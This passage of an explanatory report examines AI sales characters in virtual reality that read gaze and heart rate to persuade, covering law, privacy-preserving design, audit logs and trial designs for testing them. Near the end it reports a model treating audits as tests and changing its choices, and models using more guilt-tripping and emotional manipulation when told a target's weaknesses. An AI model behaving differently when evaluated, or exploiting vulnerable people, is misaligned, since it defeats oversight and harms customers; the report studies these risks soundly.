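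The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. In its work programme, it scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The act imposes no duties yet, because the European Parliament and national governments would still have to agree to any proposal.

### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a showroom asked for eye tracking "to sharpen the picture" and also used it to time sales pitches, the FTC would have a good case. Its case would be weaker if the showroom gave no reason. Wei and colleagues found that people rated the chatbot lower once they knew about the sensing, which is some evidence that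 the omission matters to consumers.

A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small loss to a large number of people can count as substantial, so this test may cover cases that the AI Act's ban does not. But the FTC would have to show that using the body signals caused the loss, and it usually can't fine a company for a first offence. It can seek fines for fake testimonials, which a 2024 rule forbids, so using the couple in the coffeehouse would be legally risky in the United States as well.

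Illinois has the best-known biometric law in the United States. Companies need written consent to collect the data it lists, and people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The list contains retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the hand or face. It doesn't include gaze direction, pupil size, heart rate or head movement, although head movement can identify people. The camera images used to compute gaze may show the iris, but apps generally don't receive them.

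Face tracking is harder to classify under the Illinois law because it may involve a scan of the face. In *Zellmer v. Meta*, a federal appeals court decided in 2024 that the law doesn't cover data that can't identify anyone. Illinois state courts don't have to follow that decision.

Several states have passed laws on neural data, which generally means measurements of activity in the nervous system. Montana's law expressly excludes downstream physical effects such as pupil dilation, and California's excludes information inferred from non-neural data. Without such exclusions, a lawyer could argue that pupil size is neural data, because the nerves that control the pupil are part of the nervous system.

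Washington's My Health My Data Act is more useful to a customer because it covers vital signs and measurements of bodily functions. A company needs her consent to collect such data for anything beyond the service she requested, and she can sue if the company doesn't get it. The act clearly applies to heart rate and perhaps to pupil size, but a company can't learn anything about a customer's health from her glances at a price panel.

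California's general privacy law covers a wider range of data. Jarin and colleagues point out that its definition of personal information includes inferences about a person. A Californian could therefore ask a large company to disclose or delete a note that she seems worried about money, but she would first have to suspect that the note existed.

### Chatbots and politics

California and New York have laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours that the companion isn't human. California requires a notice that the chatbot isn't human whenever a reasonable person could believe it was, and break reminders every three hours for users the company knows are minors. Both states also require procedures for responding to suicidal users. Neither law restricts the use of body signals. Both exclude bots used only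 for customer service, so a typical sales character would be exempt.

An older California law is more relevant to the showroom. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The bot can still sell or campaign if it clearly discloses that it is a bot.

AI characters used for political persuasion face few other limits in the United States, because the FTC's powers concern commerce and the Constitution strongly protects political speech. Since October 2025, an EU regulation has allowed advertisers to use personal data to target online political ads only if people give explicit, separate consent. A campaign that paid for a character to adapt its arguments to a voter's gaze would probably need the voter's consent first.

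### China and UNESCO

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users. The rules would forbid providers from using algorithmic manipulation or "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions, and from making psychological control or addiction a design goal. Unlike the AI Act's ban, the draft does not depend on proof of significant harm, though the final wording may differ.

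The same draft would require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene in extreme cases. A European regulator might treat that assessment as high-risk emotion recognition. A companion that can't detect distress may fail to help a suicidal user, but detecting distress also gives it the information it needs to exploit that user.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It is broader than most American laws on neural data because it covers both brain data and other body data, such as eye movements, that companies use to infer mental states. However, it only advises governments, so a customer can't use it to sue a company.

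### The showroom under current law

The table applies these rules to the invented car showroom, assuming that the visitor is an adult.

| What the dealer's character does | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Lies about the car or the loan | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Stages a conversation with a fake satisfied customer | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Secretly uses her gaze to choose arguments | Unlawful, because data protection law requires the dealer to tell her | Lawful in most states, unless the dealer has misled her about it |
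| Uses her gaze with her informed consent | Generally lawful, unless significant harm is likely | Generally lawful |
| Uses her heart rate | Probably needs explicit consent | Needs consent in Washington; few limits in many other states |
| Offers her a personal discount because she seems worried | The dealer must disclose that it personalised the price automatically | New York requires a similar notice |

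The character mentioned the monthly payment but not the total of roughly $45,800. Credit laws in the EU and the United States require the lender to disclose the total before the buyer signs, so she would see it, but probably only after she had chosen the car. No rule requires the character to mention it when she is staring at the price and wondering whether she can afford it.

If the visitor had agreed to the eye tracking, most of what troubled people about the original example would be legal. A European regulator could object only if it considered the loan significantly harmful or the practice unfair under consumer law.

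The EU's right of withdrawal may protect her better than any rule about AI. It usually gives consumers who buy at a distance 14 days to change their minds. This should cover an order placed in a headset, unless the dealer had the car made to her specifications. The comparable US federal rule gives three days and doesn't cover purchases made entirely online.

### Rosenberg's proposed ban

Rosenberg proposes banning any AI agent that tries to influence someone, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats the process in real time. He also wants virtual salespeople to look different from real ones and to announce their sponsors, and he would ban characters that use the user's facial features.

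EU law already contains versions of some of these ideas, including the duty to disclose AI and emotion recognition. The ban would be a much larger change because a regulator would no longer have to prove that the agent distorted anyone's decision or caused significant harm, only that it ran the loop.

Rosenberg's definition, read literally, also covers an ordinary text chatbot that answers a user's objections. If a user tells a charity's chatbot "I can't afford £20" and it suggests £5, it has detected a reaction and adjusted its tactics. Few people would want to ban such a chatbot. The definition would also miss some systems that Rosenberg should worry about, such as a character that adapts just once in each conversation, or one that follows a fixed script that software rewrites every night using the previous day's sales.

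Some useful services depend on such a loop. A coach for people giving up smoking might switch from warnings to encouragement when a user's pulse rises. A program for treating a fear of spiders might bring a virtual spider closer only once the patient has calmed down. Rosenberg accepts that imitating a user's speech and gestures could help tutors and personal assistants, but his main objection is to influence on behalf of third parties.

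A better rule would forbid an agent from using body signals to persuade people towards goals they haven't chosen. The smoking coach could then use its user's pulse to help them quit, but not to choose when to sell them a subscription. Some cases would still be difficult. An insurer's fitness coach serves both the insurer and the customer, and a lonely user may sincerely want a companion that makes it hard to leave.

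The narrower rule would probably be worth having even though there is little evidence on how much body signals improve persuasion. If they barely improve it, sellers would lose little by giving them up, and if they improve it a great deal, customers need the protection. The main drawback would be losing some helpful sales assistance, such as noticing that a customer is struggling with the small print, but a shop could provide most of that by letting the customer ask for help.

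Enforcement would be difficult because a transcript doesn't show why the character chose its words. A regulator could send testers who all speak the same lines but look at different things. For example, the character might mention monthly payments in 60% of visits when testers keep glancing at a car's price, but in 30% when they look at the car itself. With about 42 visits per group, the regulator would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting it would show that gaze affects the replies, but not that the character uses gaze to persuade.

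To establish the purpose, the regulator would need to see the agent's instructions or, if the software learned its tactics, the outcome its developers trained it to increase. If that outcome is a signed order, the fact that nobody told the software to exploit doubt hardly matters. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, could use its powers under the Digital Omnibus to look for this evidence. It can inspect business premises, copy records, demand access to an AI system and order a company to keep its data.

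However, the AI Office is responsible mainly for systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and for those built into very large online platforms. A dealer whose character runs on another company's model would usually answer to a national authority. An order to preserve data also cannot recover data the company has already deleted. If the character ran entirely on the headset and kept no logs, an inspector might find the software but no record of how it had treated any customer.

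## How could such an agent be constrained by design?

Designers can limit a persuasive character at every step between the headset's sensors and the character's spoken reply. Most published protections obscure the data so that nobody can identify the wearer, but they do much less to hide what the wearer is looking at, which is the information a sales character needs. Wearers would be better protected if body signals never reached the software that chooses and times the arguments, or if the character had no sales target. Outsiders can't easily check either measure, so both depend on good records.

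### At the sensor

A headset can process gaze data itself and send apps only events, such as the user selecting a price panel. Apple's Vision Pro works this way. With this design, the character in the invented car showroom would not have received data on the visitor's four glances at the price.

Processing the data on the device keeps the readings off a company's servers, where hackers or employees could get at them, but doesn't by itself prevent the character from using them to persuade. A small language model running on the headset could still use the visitor's glances to choose the same argument that a model on a server would.

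Other protections alter the camera images from which the headset computes gaze. *PrivateEyes* (Gupta, Muthumariappan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that replaces images of a wearer's eyes with synthetic ones. These hide the iris pattern but preserve the gaze direction, so they help a company share eye images safely but don't hinder a persuasive character that uses where the wearer is looking.

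All of these measures require the wearer to trust the headset's maker. In their review of motion privacy, Ibragimov and colleagues point out that only physical measures, such as covering the eye-tracking sensors or deliberately moving differently, can keep data from the maker. Only three of the 50 papers on defences in their review studied such measures. Covering the sensors would disable menus that people control with their eyes. Deliberately moving differently is tiring and can backfire, as it did for some of the card players who tried to hide their choices.

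### In the stream

If apps do receive continuous gaze data, the platform can first make it less precise. Wilson, Ibragimov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Privacy-Preserving Gaze Data Streaming in Immersive Interactive Virtual Reality*, using recordings of 26 people making sandwiches in a virtual shop. Without protection, a program identified the right person 26.9% of the time from five seconds of gaze data and 67.3% of the time from 90 seconds. The best protection reduced the 90-second rate to 14.1%, still nearly four times the rate expected from random guessing.

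Eighteen people then played a shooting game that they controlled with their eyes, while software altered their gaze data live.

| Protection | What it does to the gaze data | Does it make people harder to identify? | Effect on players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Adds a new error to every reading | Yes | Largest loss of usability |
| Lower resolution | Rounds each direction to a coarser grid | Yes | Some loss, but usability stayed high |
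| Lower sampling rate | Repeats an old reading instead of supplying a new one | No | Not tested in the game |
| Smoothing | Averages recent readings, giving the newest the most weight | Yes | No clear loss, but only eight people tried it |

Lowering the sampling rate probably failed because the remaining readings were still genuine. Adding even weak noise significantly reduced usability when players had to hold their gaze on a target for half a second, but only strong noise did so when they confirmed each choice with a pinch. A platform that uses pinching could therefore apply stronger protection without significantly reducing usability.

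Many researchers estimate how privacy protections affect the user's experience without asking anyone to use the protected system. Of the 30 papers in Ibragimov and colleagues' review that proposed physical or live protections, only ten included a user study. In *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?*, Ibragimov and Ragan (2026) showed 286 people recordings from the game Beat Saber in which software had shifted the movements by 1 to 11 centimetres. Viewers' ratings of qualities such as accuracy and trustworthiness explained their willingness to share a recording much better than the size of the shift did. The participants judged finished recordings, so the result may not apply to live use.

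A more basic problem is that these protections mostly guard against identification. Ibragimov and colleagues found that 42 of the 50 papers on defences tried to prevent it, while only one tried to hide a person's thoughts or feelings. Wilson and colleagues counted it as an advantage if the altered data still showed which plate of ingredients someone was looking at, but a sales character could use the same kind of data to tell when someone is looking at a price panel.

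Suppose the platform adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 degrees to each gaze reading. If the visitor looks at the panel for one second and the headset takes 72 readings, the error in their average is

5° / √72 ≈ 0.6°,

or about 2 centimetres at a distance of two metres. The noise would hide the fine eye movements that help to identify her but not her interest in the price. The platform could keep the error constant for several seconds so that it didn't average out, but then her menu selections would also miss their targets.

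A lower sampling rate is hardly more effective. At one reading a second, the app would still record her looking at the panel in about nine of the 24 readings in turn 5, compared with two of 22 in a typical earlier turn.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way to add noise with a mathematical guarantee. Let *M* be the program that adds the noise, and let *D* and *D*′ be two possible sets of data that differ only in the item to be protected, such as one person's recording. The program is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs *S*,

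P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*).

When ε is small, the two sets of data are almost equally likely to produce any given output, so the output reveals little about which one is real.

Steil and Huang (2018), in *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy*, applied differential privacy to the eye movements of 20 people reading in virtual reality. Their method hid the readers' identity and gender, but software could still tell what type of document they were reading. That is a good result for a reading app, but it also means the privacy guarantee may not cover the information a persuader most wants.

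The guarantee weakens as an app collects more readings from the same person. If each reading has ε = 0.1, one reading can change the odds between two possibilities by a factor of at most 1.11. The simplest way to combine readings is to add their ε values, so 72 readings give ε = 7.2 and raise that limit to about 1,340. To keep the guarantee strong, a platform would have to add far more noise or release far fewer readings.

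Protecting gaze data also adds delay. Wilson and colleagues note that one differentially private method for live gaze takes about 8 milliseconds, while a total delay of 15 to 20 milliseconds in virtual reality can cause nausea. The added delay would matter for drawing the scene but hardly for a conversation in which replies take more than a second. The headset could therefore use exact gaze data for its own graphics and give apps a slower, privacy-protected copy.

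### The streams that remain open

An app can ignore a protected signal and use an unprotected one. In *Toward Multimodal Privacy in XR* (2025), Ibragimov, Wilson and colleagues tested four protections for eye data and ten for body movement. Altering eye data alone reduced identification moderately, and altering body movement reduced it more. Carefully chosen pairs of protections reduced the identification rate from 80.3% to 26.3% in casual apps such as VRChat and from 84.8% to 26.1% in competitive games such as Beat Saber. Many other pairs failed to prevent identification, so a platform can't assume that two protections that work separately will work together.

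Some of the data a headset sends out doesn't need to be accurate. *Priv360* (Mirzakhani and Carlsson, 2026) protects people watching 360-degree video by sending the server a deliberately inaccurate head position while leaving the wearer's view intact. The server that writes a character's lines needs even less, because it can carry on a conversation without data on where the visitor's head is pointing.

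Withholding gaze data doesn't fully protect it either, since Maynard and colleagues showed in 2026 that an app can estimate gaze even without eye-tracking access. Voice is even harder to protect, because the character can't hold a conversation without knowing what the customer says. Software on the headset could turn her speech into text and send only the words. That would hide her tone but also remove useful information, such as whether she was joking.

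### Keeping gaze out of the argument

A designer can also let gaze control the graphics and menus while keeping it out of the prompt from which the language model composes its arguments. Let *w* be everything the visitor has said or deliberately selected, *g* and *g*′ two different records of her gaze, and *y* a possible reply. The barrier works if

P(*y* | *w*, *g*) = P(*y* | *w*, *g*′)

for every reply and every pair of gaze records. If only her glances had been different, each reply would have been exactly as likely.

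Keeping gaze data from the model takes more than removing one line from the prompt, because the same information can get in indirectly. For example, if a price panel grows when the visitor looks at it, and a script adds the panel's change in size to the prompt, the model has evidence that she looked at the price without receiving any gaze data. Designers would have to trace every event that enters the prompt back to its cause.

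The barrier must also cover timing and body language. In the experiments on moral questions, the computer used gaze only to decide when to ask for an answer, and the wording stayed the same. A character could time its questions this way even if its prompt contained no gaze data. It could also lean forward whenever the visitor looked at the order form, and a transcript wouldn't show the movement.

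The main weakness is enforcement. If the dealer writes both the software that reads her gaze and the software that talks to her, only the dealer's promise keeps the two apart. A platform could strengthen that separation by running the gaze software in a sealed compartment, where it can draw objects and operate menus but can't send messages to the rest of the app. Apple already uses a similar separation between streaming software and the app the user sees.

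A strict barrier also blocks some useful features. *From Gaze to Data* suggests that generative AI could use gaze to adapt its content to what a person needs. A reading assistant, for example, could notice when someone is stuck on a paragraph. The barrier could allow a narrow exception for requests. If the visitor looks at a car and asks "How far does this one go?", the headset could tell the character only which car she means. She would get most of the convenience without the character monitoring her hesitation.

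### The agent's goal

An agent without sensors will still press a customer if its developer tells it to sell. In the e-book experiment, instructions to persuade more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Personal information added very little to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment with almost 77,000 people. Wei and colleagues' chatbot changed opinions about twice as often with body signals as without them, but the version that used them also had extra instructions, and the study was small. On this evidence, removing the goal of selling would probably protect customers more than removing the eye tracker.

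Designers of a character that follows written instructions can replace "get a signed order today" with something like "help the visitor find a car that meets the needs she describes". If the showroom software learns from many customers, its designers could reward accurate answers instead of orders, and leave changes of opinion out of the reward too.

Replacing a sales target with another goal can bring the problem back. An agent rewarded for long conversations may learn to make leaving awkward, and one rewarded for high ratings may learn to flatter. A company can also select for sales without giving any agent a sales target. Suppose a dealer tries 20 versions of a character whose sales rates vary around 10%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the dealer measures the rates accurately and keeps the best seller, the sales rate will rise to about 11.9% on average. A rule about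 goals therefore also has to cover how the company chooses between versions.

Few dealers would willingly pay for a salesman that doesn't try to sell. As a compromise, the software could learn which tactics sell best overall, so the character could still sell well, but not which work best on people with particular body signals, such as a nervous glance. It would estimate E[*r* | *a*], the average outcome *r* of each tactic *a*, and delete the gaze and heart-rate features *x* needed to estimate E[*r* | *x*, *a*].

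### Signs and labels

Wei and colleagues propose that an agent that adapts to body signals should show people when it is using those signals, offer a genuine mode without sensing, and keep an audit trail. They haven't tested any of these proposals.

The sign would stay visible whenever the agent had access to body signals and would show when the agent was using them to adapt its replies. Wei and colleagues want it to describe the flow of data, for example "this character is receiving your heart rate", rather than display a possibly wrong guess about the user's mood. Users could open it for more detail without interrupting every turn. The sign should distinguish access from use because many headsets track the eyes constantly to operate menus. A plain eye-tracking light would always be on, and people would soon stop noticing it.

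The platform should draw the sign itself, because an app that controls the whole scene could cover it or display a false one. Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues (2025) studied the related problem of telling bystanders that someone's headset is sensing them. They recommend signs that adapt to the situation and, in sensitive settings, engage more than one sense. A wearer absorbed in conversation might miss a small icon but notice a short sound, though the study doesn't show whether such signs would work for wearers.

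AI and sponsored characters could carry a mark, such as a coloured outline with the sponsor's name beside it. The mark would have to stay with the figure, because a notice at the entrance wouldn't help someone pick out the AI characters in the invented town meeting. It would also expose the happy couple in Rosenberg's coffeehouse. But if most AI characters carried a mark, visitors might assume any figure without one was a real person, which would help anyone who left the mark off.

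Labels don't reliably make people harder to persuade. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that messages labelled as AI-generated remain influential. "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference in the e-book experiment. In Wei and colleagues' study, people rated the chatbot lower after learning about the sensing, but their opinions moved about as much as before. The order of the conversations could also explain this. A sign is still worth having because it lets people leave, complain or turn the sensing off.

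### A mode without sensing

Wei and colleagues argue that people should be able to turn off adaptation to body signals at any point in the conversation without losing the service. Turning off adaptation should remove both the readings and the instructions for using them, since a model still instructed to infer a mood may guess one from the person's words.

A visitor to the showroom who refused eye tracking would still have the car, the character and the answers to her questions. If she had been using her eyes to operate menus, she could point with her hand instead. The platform could also give the app the same response it gets from a headset with no eye tracker, so that the dealer couldn't tell she had refused. Otherwise, if she turned off the tracking just after hearing the price, she would reveal the worry she wanted to hide.

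Visitors should be able to allow or refuse each use of a sensor, as well as the sensor itself. Bozkir and colleagues found that people were more comfortable with eye tracking when its use benefited them. Many visitors might therefore allow eye tracking for menus but refuse it for sales, which a single switch would not let them do.

Defaults are likely to matter more than the switch itself, because many people never change their settings. If sensing for persuasion is on by default, the mode without it will mainly protect people who already know about the risk. Having it off by default would protect more people, but only if the character couldn't keep asking them to turn it on. Even with it off, the character can still argue, flatter and listen, so this mode protects only against the use of body signals.

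### The audit trail

A transcript doesn't show why a character said something, so Wei and colleagues propose logging which signals were available, when the model received them, and which instructions for adapting to them were active. An investigator would need a few more details to understand why the showroom character brought up monthly payments. One entry might look like this.

| Item | Invented entry for the reply to turn 5 | Part of Wei and colleagues' proposal? |
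|---|---|---|
| Conversation and turn | Conversation 4182, turn 5 | No |
| Signals available | Gaze, pupil diameter, heart rate | Yes |
| Readings given to the model | Price panel 9.1 s in four glances; pupil variation 0.31 mm; heart rate 81 | No |
| Time when the model received them | 14:06:31 | Yes |
| Instructions for adapting | Infer the visitor's state, choose a tone, don't mention the sensors | Yes |
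| Goal and sponsor | Signed order today, for the dealer | No |
| Model | Name and exact version | No |
| User's settings | Sensing on, sign visible | No |
| Reply | Most people spread the payments, which would come to about $636 a month | No |
| Result used for training | No order yet | No |

The goal shows whose interests the reading served, the user's settings show whether she had refused the sensing, and the last line shows what the software could learn from the exchange. Storage would cost almost nothing. A million conversations, with seven 2-kilobyte entries each, would take up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

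A dishonest developer could leave things out of the app's log. Each entry can include a code computed from the one before it, which makes later changes easy to detect but doesn't prevent the developer from writing a false entry. The platform could keep its own record of the data it gave the app. An investigator could compare that record with the developer's log and ask what the app did with any readings missing from the log. This wouldn't work for readings from a smartwatch that the platform didn't control.

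If the software has learned its tactics from sales, the entries for its goal and training results would matter more than the entry for its instructions.

A log creates its own privacy risk, since it links a named customer's reactions to what she was discussing. Bozkir and colleagues found that people were less comfortable when other humans could see their data, which an audit requires. A company could store the entries under a random code, encrypt them and delete them after a fixed period, but if the period is too short, the evidence may be gone before anyone complains.

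### Preparing users

Fan and colleagues tested whether a roughly 15-minute lesson could make people harder for AI to persuade. In their tutorial, LLMimic, users play a language model in training. They first predict the next word in a text, then learn to imitate sample answers, and finally pick the better of two acceptable answers. The examples include manipulative messages and show how a model uses emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

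In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to watch a video about the history of AI or complete a tutorial. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular cause, and one helped with a hotel booking while promoting "featured" hotels.

The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower in the tutorial group than in the video group (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). In the video group, 32.4% of people agreed to pay the chatbot that had no cause. If the average effect applied to that chatbot, the tutorial would reduce this to about 22%. The upper end of the interval is close to 1, so the true benefit could be very small.

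It isn't clear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI, but those ratings didn't predict who resisted. It also reduced persuasion in all three conversations, including the one for charity, so it may have made people warier of AI in general. People in the tutorial group who agreed to pay showed some sign of better judgement. They offered more to the charity than those in the video group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82), but these comparisons involve few people.

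Participants knew they wouldn't lose real money, and Fan and colleagues didn't test whether the effect lasted. The chatbots adapted to people's demographic details but had no access to body signals, and nobody wore a headset. Someone who had completed the tutorial still couldn't tell that her glances at a price had prompted the character's next remark. A headset version could replay users' own gaze and let them play the seller, choosing what to say after each glance.

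## How could such an agent be tested?

Existing experiments don't show whether a character persuades people better because it receives their body signals or because its developers gave it better instructions. A randomised trial with a few thousand people could settle this. Companies and regulators also need quicker tests. These can show that body signals change what a character says, but not that the change persuades anyone. AI laboratories already test their models for persuasion and manipulation, but none of their tests described below uses a voice, a visible character or body signals.

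### The versions to compare

Each participant would wear the same headset, enter the same virtual showroom and have one conversation with a sales agent. Software would randomly assign each person to one of four versions of the agent, and the staff would not know which one.

| Version | Instruction to infer the person's state and adapt | Readings in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | None |
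| Instruction only | Yes | None |
| Real signals | Yes | The participant's own |
| Sham signals | Yes | Another participant's |

Half the people in each version would see a character and the other half would only hear its voice, making eight groups, or arms.

The most important comparison is between real and sham signals. In both versions, the model gets the same instruction and plausible readings, but only the real readings describe the person it is talking to. If people buy more when the readings are their own, the information in the signals must be responsible. Sham signals would also control for the change of style in Wei and colleagues' experiment, where the chatbot asked fewer questions when it had readings, because a stranger's readings should change the style too.

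The sham readings should come from someone in the same arm of the study, at the same point in the conversation, and should include that person's resting averages. If the model received one person's pulse and another's resting rate, it might wrongly classify a calm participant as alarmed. Some sham readings will still match the participant's real state by chance, since many people's hearts speed up when a stranger first contradicts them. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of information specific to that participant at that moment.

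Sham signals could also reduce sales by misleading the character, for example into consoling a cheerful customer. Real signals would then outperform sham ones even if they were no better than having no signals at all. Comparing real signals with the instruction alone avoids this problem and shows what a seller would lose if the platform withheld the data. Comparing the instruction alone with the plain version shows how much a seller gains from better prompting, which needs no sensors.

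In the arms with a visible character, its face and gestures should not respond to the signals. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether a gain came from the character's words or its body language. The trial would also be more useful with gaze data than with the heart rate and pupil size that Wei and colleagues used, because several consumer headsets share gaze data with apps.

### Telling people about the sensing

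Researchers should tell a random half of the participants in each arm about the sensing before the conversation starts. Wei and colleagues told everyone halfway through, which mixed the effect of disclosure with the effect of conversation order. They call for a study that varies disclosure between people.

Participants in every arm should hear the same announcement, for example "the character may receive measurements of your eyes". If only those in the real-signals arms heard it, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the signals from the effect of knowing about them.

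### What to measure

Participants would rate their opinion of the product from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Analysing people who initially agreed with the agent separately from those who disagreed would help distinguish strengthening a view from reversing one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) made this distinction in nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people.

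They also asked people to act on their opinions. In the public policy experiments, American participants could give part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group that the researchers had invented. In the finance experiments, people could stake a bonus on the investment strategy they had just chosen. In a showroom trial, researchers could give each person $20, let the agent try to sell them a real product, and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. If participants first wrote down the most they wanted to spend, the researchers could count how many went over that limit. A sale isn't necessarily harmful, but one above the customer's own limit is at least a warning sign.

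Four weeks later, the researchers would ask for the same opinion again to see whether the effect had lasted. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people months after an AI had influenced their political opinions, the effect had mostly faded. The researchers could also wait until this second meeting to deliver the product, explain how the agent had worked, and let people cancel. If more people cancelled after real signals than after sham ones, that would suggest the real signals had led people into choices they no longer endorsed once they understood the influence. On one of the two views of manipulation, an influence is manipulative because it leads people into such choices.

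To find out whether participants noticed the agent using their body signals, the researchers should first ask an open question about what affected its replies, since asking directly about sensors would suggest the answer. They could then ask everyone to guess whether the agent had received their signals. If people in the plain arms say yes as often as people in the real-signals arms, participants can't tell the difference.

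### How many people the trial needs

In Wei and colleagues' experiment, people moved towards the chatbot in 26% of conversations without signals. Suppose that the true figure with signals is 36%, a much smaller rise than the one they observed. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, *z*₁ = 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and *z*₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This gives

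*n* = 2.80² × (0.26 × 0.74 + 0.36 × 0.64) / 0.10² ≈ 332.

Eight arms of 332 people would require 2,656 participants, more than a hundred times as many as the 24 tested so far. Half of each arm would know about the sensing. Among those who didn't, 332 would talk to an agent receiving real signals and 332 to one receiving sham signals, counting both the people who saw a character and those who only heard it. The main comparison would have enough people even if it included only those who didn't know about the sensing.

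Wei and colleagues had about 46 usable conversations in each condition. Even if these had been independent, the true figure would have had to rise from 26% to about 54% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. They observed 53%.

The larger trial is affordable. Paying each participant AU$20, as Wei and colleagues did, would cost about AU$53,000. A laboratory running six sessions a day on each of ten headsets would finish in about 45 working days. If a fifth of the participants didn't return after four weeks, the researchers would need 415 people in each arm to keep the same statistical power at the follow-up.

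Some questions would still take too many participants to answer. Detecting a rise from 26% to 28%, about the smallest gain in the experiments on gaze and timing, would take about 7,700 people in each group. It is also much harder to test whether a face strengthens the effect of the signals than to test whether the signals have an effect, because researchers have to compare two differences, each with its own random error. If real signals added 10 points when people see a character and 5 points when they don't, detecting that gap would take about 2,600 people in each of four groups.

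### Tests without human subjects

A tester with access to the agent can find out within hours whether body signals affect its words. The tester stops a recorded conversation just before one of the agent's replies and has the agent write that reply many times. In half the runs, the gaze data shows the customer looking at the price, and in the other half it shows her looking at the car. Everything else stays the same. If the agent brings up monthly payments much more often when she looks at the price, the gaze data must be the cause.

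With 1,000 replies of each kind, this replay test would usually detect a difference of about six percentage points. Language models vary their wording at random, so the tester should compare two batches of replies produced with identical readings to see how much they differ by chance. The tester also has to record the agent's pauses and gestures as well as its words.

Replay works for only one reply at a time. Once the agent says something new, the customer's recorded answer no longer fits, so the test can't follow a feedback loop over several turns. It also doesn't show that the new reply is more persuasive. Software that keeps learning from its sales could pass the test one month and fail it the next, so testers would have to repeat it.

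**Simulated users**, played by a language model, can keep a conversation going with the agent, and the tester can run thousands of conversations overnight. But a simulated customer has no body, so someone has to invent the eye-tracking and biometric readings. If the simulator raises the customer's pulse whenever she worries, and the agent treats a fast pulse as worry, the agent will seem to read her perfectly, even though a real customer's pulse might be fast because she drank coffee.

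Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative tactics more often in conversations with simulated users than with real participants, and they suspect that the two kinds of user behave differently. They conclude that tests with simulated users can't show whether an attempt at manipulation succeeds, because success depends on a real person changing their mind.

In any test, a capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a customer. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts from one of Anthropic's audits, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. Tests that replay real recordings should be harder to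 recognise than tests that use invented conversations.

**Inspecting prompts and logs** is the easiest test, and can immediately expose an instruction such as "infer the visitor's state and don't mention the sensors". In Wei and colleagues' prototype, the model also labelled the person's state and its chosen tone, so an inspector could read what it had inferred at each turn. A label doesn't prove that the inference shaped the reply, but replaying the conversation could check that. If the software has learned its tactics from sales, an inspector would have to look for patterns across thousands of conversations, such as larger loans for people whose eyes kept returning to the price.

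### Checking for vulnerable customers

A separate test should check how the agent treats people who are tired, frightened or lonely. It could follow the method in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025), for which Liu, Xu and colleagues wrote 472 unethical persuasion tasks, such as financial scams, and 100 neutral ones. One language model then tried to persuade another, which played a person who was, for example, anxious, gullible or emotionally sensitive. The persuader received a description of the target's weaknesses in only some of the runs. A third model scored the conversations for 15 unethical tactics, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

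The models used more unethical tactics when they knew their target's weaknesses, even when the task was neutral. In neutral tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77, and its score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28. That model also refused most of the unethical tasks, so its refusals were a poor predictor of how it behaved once it agreed to persuade. The eight models in the study are now old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

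For a headset character, the tester would replace the written description with body signals and keep the customer's words the same. The agent might receive readings that suggest exhaustion for one batch of replies and calm for another. People who don't know which batch a reply came from would then score it for pressure. The agent fails if it pushes the exhausted customer harder than the calm one. Its replies can still differ in other ways, since a good salesman would suggest that an exhausted customer come back tomorrow.

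This check covers only the weaknesses the testers think of. It is also harder to interpret than Liu and colleagues' experiment, because their persuaders read about the weakness in plain words, while a headset agent has to infer it. An agent might pass only because it can't recognise exhaustion from a pulse, and then fail after an upgrade to a better model.

### What laboratories test now

Google has the most developed testing programme with human participants. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that Google's safety rules for advanced models include a category called harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Google DeepMind (2026) calls this category exploratory and says it tested Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation.

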